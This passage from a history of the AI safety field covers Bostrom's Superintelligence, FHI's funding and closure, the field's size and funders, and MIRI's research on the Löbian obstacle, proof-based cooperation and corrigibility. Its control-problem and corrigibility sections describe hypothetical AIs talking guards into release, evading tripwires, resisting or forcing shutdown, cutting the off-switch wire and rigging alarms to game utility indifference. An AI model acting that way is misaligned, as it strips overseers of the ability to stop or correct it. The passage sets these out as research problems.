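which is exponential growth. But suppose that each improvement is harder to find than the last, so that $R = rI$. Then $dI/dt = c/r$, and the growth is a straight line again, even though the machine is doing the work. The formula by itself therefore can't show that there will be an explosion. Everything depends on how quickly the difficulty rises, and nobody had measured that. Bostrom did not rule out a slow takeoff, but he wanted people to take a fast one seriously.

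*Taking superintelligence seriously*, Brundage's (2015) review of the book, collected doubts on this point. The researcher Katja Grace had used funding for various technologies as a measure of effort and found surprisingly little evidence that more effort produces faster progress. Yoshua Bengio, a leading machine-learning researcher, suspected that growing complexity might limit AI, as it also limits human brains.

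The speed of the climb from human-level AI to superintelligence matters to Bostrom because it affects how many projects succeed. If the climb takes ten years, a team with a six-month lead will still have its nearest rival close behind, but if it takes two weeks, the team will finish before the rival starts. Bostrom says such a leader may gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to let it take control of the world, in which case the future would depend on the goals of a single system.

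The economist Robin Hanson disagreed. He argued that intelligence just means having many good mental tools, so there is "no one place to improve it", and that innovation of every kind is spread over many inventors. On his view, no single project should be able to outpace the rest of the world. Brundage concluded that the book "hardly settles the issue", but he thought its advice on safety would be useful even if no one system ever became dominant.

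Bostrom then uses the orthogonality thesis and instrumental convergence to argue that a project that wins the race without solving the problem of goals should expect disaster. Giving the AI orders in plain English won't help much. Armstrong gave the example of an AI that is told to keep people safe and happy, and responds with a plan that might "entomb everyone in concrete coffins on heroin drips".

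The people who start such a project still need a way to make sure that the result does what they want. Bostrom calls this the control problem, and he divides the possible solutions into two kinds.

**Limiting capability** means restricting what the system can do. Its owners might keep it in a sealed computer, give it little hardware or information, or install tripwires that shut it down at the first sign of dangerous behaviour. They might also set up rewards and penalties that give it a reason to cooperate. These measures may work on a system not much cleverer than its guards, but a superintelligence might talk a guard into letting it out, as Yudkowsky did in his AI box games, or notice the tripwires and avoid them. If the owners restrict it enough to be sure they are safe, it may also be of little use.

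**Selecting motivation** means shaping what the system wants, so that it doesn't use its abilities against people. Bostrom discusses four ways of doing it:

- writing the goals or rules down directly
- giving the system very modest ambitions, such as answering questions while affecting the world as little as possible
- starting with a mind that already has decent motives, perhaps a copy of a human one, and making it more intelligent
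- describing a procedure by which the system can work out what to value, as in Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition

Bostrom considered limits on capability a temporary help at best, because people would have to get a superintelligence's motives right unless they intended to keep it locked up forever. He was more willing than Yudkowsky had been in 2004 to lay out a range of options, but he had no method an engineer could use. Brundage, who admired the book, wrote that none of the better solutions was detailed enough for anyone to implement soon.

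Brundage was less impressed by the last chapters, on what society should do. Bostrom proposes slowing dangerous technologies, speeding up protective ones, and developing superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity. Brundage found these proposals hard to disagree with, but pointed out that Bostrom hardly says which technologies he means or how competing companies could be persuaded to cooperate.

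*Superintelligence* became a New York Times bestseller. Elon Musk and Bill Gates recommended it, and Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, called it "the best thing I've seen" on the subject. Several leading AI researchers publicly dismissed the worry, but Bostrom had reached an audience that no one at the Singularity Institute had. In October 2015 he briefed a United Nations committee.

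### Growth and the governance programme

The book also changed the institute's finances. Sandberg gives these amounts for the main funders:

| Funder | Years | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| James Martin 21st Century School | 2006–2012 | £1.3m |
| Martin School, future technology programme | 2012–2014 | £1.2m |
| Amlin, a reinsurance company | 2013–2016 | £0.9m |
| Private individuals | before 2016 | £0.76m |
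| Open Philanthropy | 2017 | £1.6m |
| Open Philanthropy | 2018 | £13.3m |

He puts the shares for 2005 to 2016 at 60% from the Martin School, 20% from Amlin and 20% from private donors. These add up to 100% without any public research grants, so they evidently leave out the European money for the enhancement project. They also leave out Musk's 2015 gift through the Future of Life Institute. According to Brundage, $1.5 million of Musk's $10 million was to go to a centre under Bostrom.

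Amlin paid FHI to study whether insurers that all rely on the same few models of catastrophe risk might all fail together. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that spends the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, let FHI choose its own subjects. Its 2018 grant was about three times the amounts in the first four rows of the table combined, and the gift that funded it was the largest the Faculty of Philosophy had ever received. The faculty could not process new hires fast enough and later stopped hiring for FHI, so a large part of the grant remained unspent.

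Just before the pandemic, FHI had about 40 staff. It had a team working on biological risks, scholarships for doctoral students, and a two-year programme for young researchers who had not yet settled on a subject. Some of its researchers published with DeepMind. Jan Leike, who later helped develop a standard method for training language models, had spent time at FHI.

FHI's staff were good at turning a vague worry into something that people could calculate. In a 2016 paper on the "unilateralist's curse", Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Sandberg considered well-meaning groups who each decide alone whether to do something that affects everybody, such as publishing a dangerous discovery. If publishing would in fact be harmful, and each of $n$ groups independently misjudges this with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of them publishes is

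$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If ten groups could each take a harmful step alone, and each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly judging it worthwhile, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will take it, even if all of them are careful and well-meaning. "The Unilateralist's Curse" recommends that such groups defer to one another's judgement or, better, set up institutions to make the decision jointly.

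Similar reasoning led FHI to study politics. Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman had modelled a winner-takes-all race to build AI and found that such a race can push teams to favour speed over caution. Even if somebody worked out how to build a safe AI, a company or government in a hurry might not do so. In 2017 the political scientist Allan Dafoe joined FHI to set up the Governance of AI Program, which studied such problems and became the institute's largest team. It published a research agenda in 2018. That year one member, Jeffrey Ding, wrote a report disputing common beliefs about China's AI capabilities, and FHI published a long report with outside experts on the malicious use of AI. Others later proposed a "windfall clause", under which a company that made enormous profits from AI would share them widely.

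Eric Drexler, an engineer at FHI best known for his work on nanotechnology, disagreed with the picture of AI in *Superintelligence*. He argued in 2019 that most tasks don't need an agent with goals of its own. He thought companies were more likely to build many separate AI services, which could provide most of the benefits of superintelligence. His argument resembled Karnofsky's case for tools.

Former colleagues and outsiders disagree about the quality of the research. Carla Cremer, a former research scholar at FHI, told Ough that much of it was poor and perhaps harmful. She objected to treating AI, disease and climate change as separate dangers when the same institutions and incentives produce all of them. Seth Baum, who works at another institute for catastrophic risks, thought the paperclip story had become outdated because AI seemed to be developing into many systems rather than one,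 but he credited Bostrom with doing serious research to support his public statements.

### The closure

Being part of Oxford also meant following university rules. Sandberg describes the institute's last years as "a gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy". An administrator once counted 308 emails to get one small grant into FHI's account after the funder and the university had both approved it. In 2020 the faculty froze hiring and fundraising. The governance team left Oxford in 2021 to escape the restrictions and became the independent Centre for the Governance of AI. Late in 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the contracts of the remaining staff, and FHI closed on 16 April 2024.

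Oxford has said very little about why it closed FHI. In Cherwell's *Institute accused of ‘eugenics on steroids’ shut down by Oxford University*, a spokesperson called the decision difficult and thanked the researchers for an important contribution. When Ough sent the university detailed questions, it replied with a general statement that it regularly considers the best structures for its research. Chris Timpson, who became chair of the faculty in 2018, did not comment. So nearly everything known about the dispute comes from people who worked at FHI. Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, a shorter version of the story, appeared in a magazine that discloses its own funding from Open Philanthropy.

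Several insiders blame FHI too. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former senior staff member, wrote that it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". He and others describe small offences: staff used Gmail instead of the university's email, travelled without risk assessments, and once forgot to cancel a guest's SIM card, which left the faculty to pay the bill. The larger problem was that FHI had outgrown the faculty that housed it and employed mostly non-philosophers. According to Niel Bowerman, FHI's former assistant director, the faculty judged work by papers in prestigious journals, whereas FHI valued ideas that might improve the world.

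Bostrom spent little time on relations with the faculty. In his resignation letter of August 2021, Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had started the programme for young researchers, praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but called him a bad delegator who put his own research first. The letter reached the faculty, and Bostrom says it set FHI back by about a year. FHI had also asked Open Philanthropy to press the vice-chancellor for more independence. Staff told Ough that this was badly received. Sandberg concedes that the institute "did not invest enough in university politics".

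In January 2023, Bostrom published an email that he had sent to the Extropians list in 1996, when he was 23. He had written that black people are "more stupid than whites" and that he liked the sentence and thought it was true. He had also used a racial slur to describe how others would hear it. He published the email because he had learned that Émile Torres, a supporter turned critic, had found it. In his apology, he called the email disgusting and repudiated it. He also wrote that whether genes contribute to differences between groups was outside his expertise. Some readers, including some of his own staff, thought the apology made matters worse. Torres considered the email evidence that the movement around FHI was a form of eugenics.

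The university suspended Bostrom and investigated. In August 2023 it told him that it did not consider him a racist and believed his apology was sincere, and he returned to work.

The Center for Genetics and Society's *End of the Future of Humanity* suggested that Oxford was trying to distance itself from this kind of thinking. The email can't have caused the freeze, which began more than two years before the email came out, but it could have influenced the decision about contracts in late 2023. Bostrom says that when he asked, the university denied any connection and told him it lacked the capacity to manage the institute. Oxford has not contradicted him.

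The faculty does not seem to have objected to FHI's subject itself. It also housed the Global Priorities Institute, which studied related questions in a more conventional academic style and outlasted FHI. Within four months of FHI's closure, Oxford announced a new laboratory in the same faculty for "big-picture thinking" about AI, with none of the same staff.

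## How big was the community, who paid for it and how did it work?

In 2005, probably fewer than ten people earned a living by studying the risk from superhuman AI. Nobody seems to have counted then, so this is a guess based on what is known about the two institutes. Yudkowsky lived on grants from the Singularity Institute, and Bostrom had just opened FHI with three researchers who spent much of their time on human enhancement.

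Karnofsky's interview notes from February 2011 name eight people at the Singularity Institute, who shared their quarters with a changing group of visiting fellows. Not all eight worked on AI. Anna Salamon and Carl Shulman were trying to get the institute's ideas into academic journals, but Yudkowsky was writing books on rationality and Vassar was planning his expert panels. Full-time salaries ran from $36,000 to Yudkowsky's $80,000, and three of the others got room and board plus $1,500 a month. Including the few people at FHI who worked on AI, the community had perhaps a dozen members.

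*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, a survey posted on LessWrong, implies that there were about 50 full-time-equivalent technical safety researchers in 2015 (two people on half time count as one). That is too high, because the survey's author guessed each organisation's present size from its team page, LinkedIn and publications, then assumed it had been that size since its founding. For example, the survey counts 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in 2010, the year it opened. A reader who had been around in 2015 remembered at most 30 people doing such research anywhere, and the author agreed that 50 was too many.

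At the end of 2016, MIRI was still the largest technical group, with seven research fellows. Google DeepMind had three or four full-time equivalents, most of whom had just arrived, and OpenAI and Google Brain had around one each. These figures come from Seb Farquhar's *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (AI Impacts, 2017), which counted only work explicitly meant to reduce existential risk from superintelligence. His numbers for the companies rest on conversations and hearsay about hiring. He also found more than 50 organisations with some kind of safety programme, though many of these programmes consisted of a single grant.

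An informal count in September 2018 came to 37 safety researchers outside MIRI and another 38 who spent part of their time on safety. About 8,500 people attended NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, that year. The growth survey's estimate for 2022 was 300 technical researchers, plus 100 people on policy and other non-technical work. The number of technical researchers in 2020 was probably between 100 and 200, but nobody seems to have made a careful count.

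For 2025 the same author estimated about 600 technical and 500 non-technical workers. One reader noticed that each new edition raised the figures for past years, because the author kept finding people who had already been working in the field. The reader suggested that the current figures might be 50 to 100% too low. But the 2025 list is also broader than Farquhar's. It includes 50 people at the European AI Office, which is a regulator, and 15 at the AI Now Institute, which is better known for work on present-day harms. So part of the rise from about 30 people to 1,100 comes from a wider definition of the field.

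### From Peter Thiel to Open Philanthropy

The Singularity Institute ended 2004 with about $32,000. *SIAI* (2011), an outsider's reading of its tax returns for 2002 to 2009, attributes its later growth to a few large donors. Most of its public support in 2007 came from Thiel, who gave $125,000, Robert Zahra, who gave $123,000, and Brian Cartmell, who gave $75,000. The outsider had expected many small donations from enthusiasts and admitted to being wrong. The institute's reserves would not have lasted a year without new money. In early 2011 its staff told Karnofsky that they had raised $500,000 to $700,000 over the previous year, including $250,000 from Thiel. These were estimates, and the tax figures for 2010 are higher.

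Civic Intelligence, a website that compiles charities' tax returns, gives these amounts for the institute under both its names:

| Year | Income | Spending |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | $0.91m | $0.64m |
| 2011 | $0.95m | $0.96m |
| 2012 | $1.63m | $1.31m |
| 2013 | $1.72m | $0.70m |
| 2014 | $1.13m | $0.95m |
| 2015 | $1.66m | $1.65m |
| 2016 | $2.36m | $1.76m |
| 2017 | $5.94m | $2.12m |
| 2018 | $5.71m | $3.66m |

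MIRI's spending fell by almost half in 2013, after it sold the Singularity Summit and cut back its outreach. Its income more than doubled in 2017, when Open Philanthropy and an anonymous investor in the cryptocurrency Ethereum made large gifts.

Open Philanthropy began as a GiveWell project led by Karnofsky, who in 2012 had advised donors to hold back. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) set out Open Philanthropy's reasons for entering the field. MIRI and FHI each had a budget of about $1 million, and few people with real expertise in machine learning worked on the problem full time. When the Future of Life Institute offered grants that year, it received more than 300 applications totaling nearly $100 million, so there was evidently more interest than money. GiveWell still thought, as Karnofsky had in 2012, that people might build advanced tools before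 advanced agents. It also worried that researchers working closer to the arrival of advanced AI might do all the important work, making early efforts redundant. But it now considered the risk plausible, which is a different claim from the long-shot argument that Karnofsky had rejected as Pascal's Mugging.

Open Philanthropy's first grant to MIRI, in 2016, was only $500,000. Open Philanthropy (2017) said it made the grant "despite strong reservations". It was not convinced that MIRI's approach was better than the alternatives, and it had found the technical quality of the work hard to judge, even after commissioning outside reviews. In 2017 it gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years. Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, lists a further $2,652,500 over two years in 2019.

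Open Philanthropy lists the grant for 2020 as $7,703,750, while Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2020) lists it as $6,243,750, probably because another donor paid the rest. Using the higher figure, the four grants total about $14.6 million.

In 2019 and 2020, the funder wrote that it saw the pros and cons of funding MIRI much as before, so these sums are not clear evidence of growing confidence in MIRI's research. A committee set up to support effective altruism organisations chose the amounts by combining its members' judgements.

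MIRI had other rich supporters. MIRI's *Top Contributors*, updated in April 2026, credits Open Philanthropy with $15.9 million in total and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, with $5.4 million. Jaan Tallinn, who helped develop Skype, and the Thiel Foundation gave about $1.6 million each. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes mostly Tallinn's money, gave another $3.4 million. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* lists an anonymous Ethereum investor, who gave in 2018 and 2021, first among its largest donors. If the list is in order of size, this person gave more than Open Philanthropy. Intellispect, another compiler of tax data, shows that MIRI had income of $25.6 million in 2021 and spent $6.8 million. MIRI has since been able to draw on its savings. ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* shows that it took in $1.53 million in 2024 and spent $6.51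 million.

Farquhar estimated that the whole field spent $1.75 million in 2014, almost all of it at MIRI and FHI, then $3.3 million in 2015 and $6.6 million in 2016. He guessed $10.5 million for 2017. He assumed that a researcher at a company cost $300,000 a year, including computing, so a person who moved from a lightly funded non-profit to OpenAI could add roughly ten times as much to the total as before without doing any more research. He also included the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on clear thinking. He thought it might account for more than a tenth of safety spending in 2017.

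AI Impacts put the value of investors' deals with AI start-ups at about $5 billion in 2016, roughly 760 times Farquhar's figure for safety. The two figures measure somewhat different things, but no reasonable correction would close the gap. Start-ups spend investors' money on sales and offices as well as research, and the $5 billion excludes Google's and Facebook's laboratories and all universities. Farquhar left out work on verifying and auditing software that might turn out to matter for safety.

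### Forums instead of journals

Members of this community usually posted new ideas online instead of sending them to a refereed journal. In 2000 they used a mailing list, and from 2006 they used blogs, first Overcoming Bias and then LessWrong. The institute published longer or more mathematical work as technical reports on its website. The Alignment Forum, a stricter offshoot of LessWrong, opened in 2018 for research on alignment. People also met at workshops and summer programmes. The institute's early fellows came for a few months at a time, and its staff told Karnofsky that the programme brought in almost enough donations to cover its cost.

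The institute tried academic venues. *SIAI* lists several talks from 2009 at European and Asia-Pacific conferences on computing and philosophy, including Shulman's "Arms Control and Intelligence Explosions". But hardly any journals had referees who knew the subject. The institute also had reason to keep quiet about some of its work, because it feared that anything generally useful for building AGI would help people who did not care about safety.

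Karnofsky was critical of this, arguing that a group with rare insight into AI ought to be able to produce something valuable in a harmless area such as speech recognition or translation. That would earn money and show that its staff were as capable as they believed. The institute disagreed. Translation was less harmless than it looked, since the neural-network design behind GPT came from Google's 2017 work on machine translation. But Karnofsky's main point was that outsiders had little to judge the institute by, and posting more essays on LessWrong didn't change that.

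Posting had advantages. Anyone could take part, which mattered in a field whose best-known writer had never been to college. An argument could get detailed objections within hours, and the objections stayed on the page for later readers. Karnofsky posted his critique of the institute on LessWrong, and the institute's staff answered him in the comments. Since AI started moving quickly, people have defended posting mainly because it is fast. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer for *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, and that this is a very long time at the frontier of AI. Most machine-learning researchers also post their papers before peer review, but they usually then submit them to a conference, while LessWrong posts often went no further.

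Bypassing ordinary machine-learning venues hurt the community's credibility. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal who works on alignment, told Transformer that until recently most academics had written the community off as "very fringe". In a 2023 LessWrong post, he wrote that safety researchers outside academia gave him three reasons for not publishing in those venues: they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, they didn't know how to write such papers, and they were too busy. He also warned that academics who came across some of the site's favourite claims, such as that AIs will be rational agents, concluded that its users were very sure of themselves and knew very little. The Alignment Forum is harder to join than LessWrong. Even people who work on alignment for a living have to win the trust of existing members, typically by posting good work on LessWrong first.

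*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) includes a pilot study of ten alignment papers. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external test of its main claim, although nine discussed their limitations. The sample is very small, and Navaie did all the coding himself. He didn't examine papers from the rest of machine learning, so the study can't show whether they do any better.

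### Rationalists, effective altruists and transhumanists

Much of the early audience came from transhumanism. In 2005 the Singularity Institute gave talks at a conference on life extension and at the Terasem Foundation, a transhumanist group. Even the outsider who read the institute's tax returns belonged to Alcor, which freezes people after death in the hope that someone will one day revive them.

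Yudkowsky's essays then drew in the rationalist community, the readers and writers of Overcoming Bias and LessWrong. Many of them wanted to think more clearly in general, and AI was one of several subjects that interested them. Effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to look for the ways of doing the most good, grew up alongside this community and shared many members. Effective altruists began mostly with causes such as malaria nets and deworming. Some came to AI by similar reasoning, that if a danger threatens everyone and only a few dozen people work on it, one more researcher or dollar might do an unusual amount of good. Donors could accept this argument without believing in the Singularity or wanting to live forever.

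The groups overlapped but were not the same. GiveWell was at the centre of effective altruism when Karnofsky advised against giving to the Singularity Institute. According to Transformer, effective altruists do only a small part of all work on global health or animal welfare, but they dominate AI safety, partly because they arrived so early. The community was small enough that people kept meeting again in new roles. By 2015 Muehlhauser had left MIRI and was an analyst at GiveWell. In its overview of the risks, GiveWell referred readers to a collection of objections and replies that he had written, and disclosed his former job.

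In "Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety" (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues studied how this community produces what it regards as knowledge. They analysed four of its activities: web forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions. They concluded that once-separate groups interested in effective altruism, existential risk and the long-term future had merged into a single "epistemic community", with shared values and its own ways of deciding what is true. To illustrate how the activities support one another, they describe an imaginary student who reads *Superintelligence* in a campus group, finds the forums, takes a job building language models and spends her evenings reading safety posts. People like her now work in companies, universities and policy organisations, and Ahmed and colleagues argue that outsiders need to understand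 the culture she comes from to weigh its claims.

That account fits the 2020s well, but it fits the years before 2014 less well because there were almost no prizes then and very few jobs to advise anyone about. Ahmed and colleagues also chose not to examine rival groups in depth, such as AI ethics researchers who focus on present-day harms. Their study therefore shows that AI safety researchers form a community, but we can't use it to judge whether that community is more closed than other young fields.

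### Was it too closed?

Critics usually complain that people who share friends, funders and assumptions stop noticing each other's mistakes. Transformer, which is itself funded mainly by Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), describes safety researchers who live with, date and work beside one another in a few buildings in London and the San Francisco Bay Area. A field can stay narrow without anyone intending it. Alex Altair, who was hiring for a small research group, explained that he could simply message someone he knew but had to vet a stranger.

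*Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* (Duncan, 2026), a hostile essay by a software engineer, goes further and describes the rationalists as something like a church. Duncan recounts a ceremony in Berkeley in December 2025. Nearly five hundred people, some of them employees of AI organisations, listened to a choir while the lights went down, and the organiser told them he didn't think they were going to make it. Duncan says this is a social scene, not a conspiracy. The ceremony has no bearing on whether AI is dangerous, but it may make it harder for someone who attended to tell their friends that the danger is exaggerated.

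Defenders can reply that they went looking for disagreement. Before he became a donor, Tallinn spent several days going around the Bay Area looking for someone with a good rebuttal, and he found nobody. GiveWell wrote to senior computer scientists, attended the Future of Life Institute's 2015 conference and read a published exchange about *Superintelligence*, and it thought most of the critics had missed the best arguments. These searches are some evidence in the community's favour. But Karnofsky had already told the institute in 2011 that the lack of good answers might only mean that the people best able to give them were ignoring it. The community was easy to ignore because it published mostly on its own forums.

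Another worry is that the field depended on one donor, Open Philanthropy. A researcher it turned down had few other places to apply, and its mistakes could shape the whole field. FHI relied heavily on Open Philanthropy after 2017, and in March 2017 the donor also promised OpenAI $30 million, almost three times what Farquhar expected the entire field to spend that year. MIRI is a partial counterexample, because its main funder supported its research programme despite doubting it, and cryptocurrency donors later gave it enough to continue whatever funders thought of its work. Few other groups were as fortunate. Public agencies showed little interest in alignment, so there was often no realistic alternative to Open Philanthropy's money.

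Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her work on bias in AI, and Émile Torres made a more radical criticism in "The TESCREAL Bundle" (2024). TESCREAL is an acronym for seven overlapping movements, among them transhumanism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a leading moral priority. Gebru and Torres trace these movements back to twentieth-century eugenics, whose supporters also hoped to perfect humanity. They argue that the same ideas drive the race to build AGI, and that talk of "safety" helps the companies involved escape responsibility for the harm they do now. They want engineers to build systems for well-defined tasks because, in their view, nobody can properly test a machine that is supposed to do everything.

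The early history gives Gebru and Torres some support. The Singularity Institute set out to build a superhuman AI, and Bostrom and Yudkowsky met among transhumanists who hoped to redesign people. But the label groups Kurzweil, who welcomed the Singularity, with Yudkowsky, who came to expect it to kill everyone. It also doesn't explain why Wiener worried about machines with the wrong purpose in 1960, or why Stuart Russell, a mainstream computer scientist, later took up the same worry. An argument can also be correct even if its origins are disreputable. Omohundro's reasoning about a chess robot, for example, doesn't depend on anyone's views about human enhancement. On the practical question, Gebru and Torres agree with the present leaders of MIRI that nobody should be building AGI.

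## What did MIRI's researchers work on, and what did outsiders make of it?

From 2013 MIRI's staff mostly did mathematics. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, explained why and listed the problems they hoped to solve. Nate Soares became MIRI's executive director in 2015. "Agent foundations" became the usual name for the programme, which was mathematical research on how an ideal reasoner should predict, decide and modify itself.

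### Why mathematics came before experiments

Soares and Fallenstein thought that experiments on existing systems wouldn't settle much about a superintelligent one, since a powerful search process may find solutions that its designers never considered. They cited a 2002 computer program that evolved electronic circuits. Its makers wanted an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal, but the program turned tracks on the circuit board into a makeshift radio that amplified signals from nearby computers. It could not have found this solution in a simulation containing only the parts that seemed relevant.

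Soares and Fallenstein argued that engineers can't rely on a machine in situations they haven't tested unless they know exactly what problem it should solve and why its design solves that problem. Nobody could study the design yet, but researchers could already try to state the problem. The two compared this to the history of computer chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mechanism could play chess, because the position on the board does not determine the next move. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal solution, in which a machine works backwards through the tree of all possible moves. No real computer can search the whole tree, but programmers now knew what their shortcuts had to approximate.

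MIRI wanted something similar for intelligence in general. In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers*, Soares (2016) described the method as imagining how to design a safe AI in theory, perhaps on a computer the size of Jupiter, and looking for obstacles that nobody could overcome even then.

Chess is a favourable example. Soares and Fallenstein admitted that in many other cases engineers had built something first and understood it later, but they thought this too dangerous when mistakes could endanger lives. They also admitted that their choice of problems could seem strange. Some people thought the work on decisions and uncertainty sounded like general AI theory, and a solution might indeed help people build any kind of intelligent machine, safe or not. Soares and Fallenstein left out program verification, which they considered crucial,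 because plenty of researchers were already working on it.

MIRI's researchers did not expect an AI to share its makers' aims just because it understood them. They pointed out that people use contraceptives even though they understand that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction.

The programme produced dozens of papers and technical notes. Five results from 2013 to 2016 show what the work was like.

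### Trusting a successor

An AI that improves itself has to decide whether to switch on a new version. It can't check in advance everything the new version will do, because if it could, the new version would not be any smarter. So it needs a general reason to trust its successor. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, tried to find one in formal logic. They called agents "tiling" if each approves the construction of another very similar agent, which approves another, like a repeating pattern of tiles.

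Suppose that a machine called Parent acts only when it can prove, from a set of axioms $T$ that includes ordinary arithmetic, that the action is safe. Parent is considering whether to build Successor, which follows the same rule and uses the same axioms. Parent would like to reason as follows:

1. Successor will do something only if $T$ proves that it is safe.
2. Whatever $T$ proves is true.
3. Therefore whatever Successor does will be safe.

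People would accept this argument without much thought, but Parent can't, because it has no proof that whatever $T$ proves is true. The logician Martin Löb showed why in 1955. Write $T \vdash P$ if $T$ proves the statement $P$, and write $\Box P$ for the statement, inside arithmetic, that such a proof exists. Löb's theorem is:

$$\text{if } T \vdash (\Box P \rightarrow P), \text{ then } T \vdash P$$

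$T$ can prove "if $P$ is provable, then $P$ is true" only when it can prove $P$ anyway. For Parent, $P$ is the statement that a particular action of Successor's is safe. Parent can't infer "this is safe" from "Successor has proved this safe" unless it can prove the action safe by itself. It would have to do so for every action Successor might take, which is the work it was trying to avoid.

It doesn't help to add an axiom to $T$ stating that everything provable from the enlarged set is true. The enlarged set would then prove that if $0=1$ is provable, $0=1$ is true. By Löb's theorem it would therefore prove $0=1$, and from that contradiction it could prove any action safe.

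MIRI called this the Löbian obstacle. Parent can get around it by giving Successor weaker axioms than its own, but Successor must then give its successor even weaker ones. An adviser to Open Philanthropy suggested starting with enough extra axioms for any chosen finite number of generations. Soares agreed that this helps in a sense, but MIRI never planned to run such a machine. He regarded the obstacle as a symptom of a gap in the theory of reasoning, and thought that picking a big number would leave the gap in place.

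A more serious doubt is whether the obstacle applies to real AI systems, which don't decide what to do by proving theorems. In 2014 Soares and Fallenstein wrote that many of the same difficulties carried over to early attempts at combining logic with probability. In *Understanding Trust* (2025), Demski, Hsia and Rapoport credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing in 2013 that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason probabilistically. Armstrong hadn't shown that such agents would approve similar successors, but Demski and colleagues sketch conditions under which agents that maximise expected utility would. If their sketches hold up, the Löbian obstacle is a problem for machines that require proof, but probably not for self-improving machines in general.

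### Cooperation by proof

Löb's theorem was more helpful in the prisoner's dilemma, a standard problem in game theory. Two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 2 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 points and the other player gets none. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so two players who reason this way get 1 point each instead of the 2 they would get by cooperating.

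Soares and Fallenstein considered a program playing against an exact copy of itself. The copies must make the same choice, so they get 2 points each if they cooperate and 1 point each if they defect. But under the standard theory of causal reasoning, each copy should still defect, because neither can physically affect the other. An AI might face opponents who can predict it fairly well, so MIRI wanted a theory that handled such cases, including opponents that are not exact copies.

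In 2014 Mihály Bárász, Yudkowsky and four colleagues considered programs that can read each other's source code before they play. Earlier researchers had shown that a program can safely cooperate with an identical copy of itself, but a trivial difference, such as a variable name, would end the cooperation. The new paper described a program called FairBot, which cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it and defects otherwise.

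When two FairBots meet, each is waiting for proof about the other, so one might expect them to get stuck and defect. They actually cooperate, and the proof is short:

1. Let $P$ be the statement that both FairBots cooperate.
2. Suppose that $P$ is provable. Then each FairBot will find a proof that the other cooperates, so each will cooperate, and $P$ is true.
3. Arithmetic can carry out this little argument itself, so it proves $\Box P \rightarrow P$.
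4. By Löb's theorem, arithmetic proves $P$. Both programs find the proof and cooperate.

The proof depends on what the programs do, not on how they are written, so two FairBots in different programming languages will also cooperate. No opponent can exploit FairBot, as long as arithmetic proves only true statements, because it cooperates only after proving that its opponent will. FairBot cooperates even with a program that always cooperates, although it would score more by defecting. The same paper described a variant called PrudentBot, which defects against such programs but still cooperates with FairBot and with itself.

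FairBot has unlimited time to search for proofs, which no real program has. Andrew Critch, another MIRI researcher, later proved a version of Löb's theorem for programs with limited memory and computing speed, and showed that such programs can still cooperate. But each program must still be simple enough for the others to prove theorems about it. Nobody can prove such theorems about the large neural networks that companies now use, even with the full source code.

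### A machine that doesn't mind being switched off

Omohundro had argued that a chess robot would resist being unplugged. Soares and Fallenstein wanted to design an AI that wouldn't. They called such an AI "corrigible", meaning that it reasons as if it might be flawed and lets people correct it. As a simple test case they used the shutdown problem, in which a machine should shut down when somebody presses a button, but shouldn't try to press the button itself or stop anyone else from pressing it.

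The 2015 paper "Corrigibility", by Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Armstrong, examined some attempts to design a machine that would let people shut it down. Suppose a machine gets one score for doing its normal work and another for shutting down when somebody presses a button. If it expects 100 points from work and 10 from shutting down, it will stop people from pressing the button. If the scores are the other way round, it will press the button itself or frighten someone into pressing it.

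Armstrong proposed paying the machine compensation, an idea called "utility indifference". In the example, the machine would get a bonus of 90 points if somebody pressed the button, so it would expect 100 points either way. In general, let $N(a)$ be the normal score that the machine expects after taking action $a$ if nobody presses the button, and let $S(a)$ be the shutdown score that it expects if somebody does. The bonus is $N(a)-S(a)$. If the chance of a press is $p$, the machine's expected score for action $a$ is

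$$(1-p)\,N(a) + p\,\bigl[S(a) + N(a) - S(a)\bigr] = N(a)$$

The chance $p$ has dropped out, so the machine gains nothing by raising or lowering it. But the machine now judges every action only by what happens if nobody presses the button. It will tear out the wire connecting the button to its motor if the copper would yield one extra paperclip, because the wire is useless when nobody presses the button. For the same reason, it may build helpers that have no off switch.

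It may also try to get itself switched off at particular times. Suppose a mining robot has a 50% chance of finding rich ore, worth 100 points, and a 50% chance of finding nothing, so it expects 50 points. If it rigs an alarm that makes people press the button whenever there is no ore, then the button stays unpressed only when there is ore, and $N(a)$ rises to 100. The formula now favours rigging the alarm, even though the robot finds no more ore than before.

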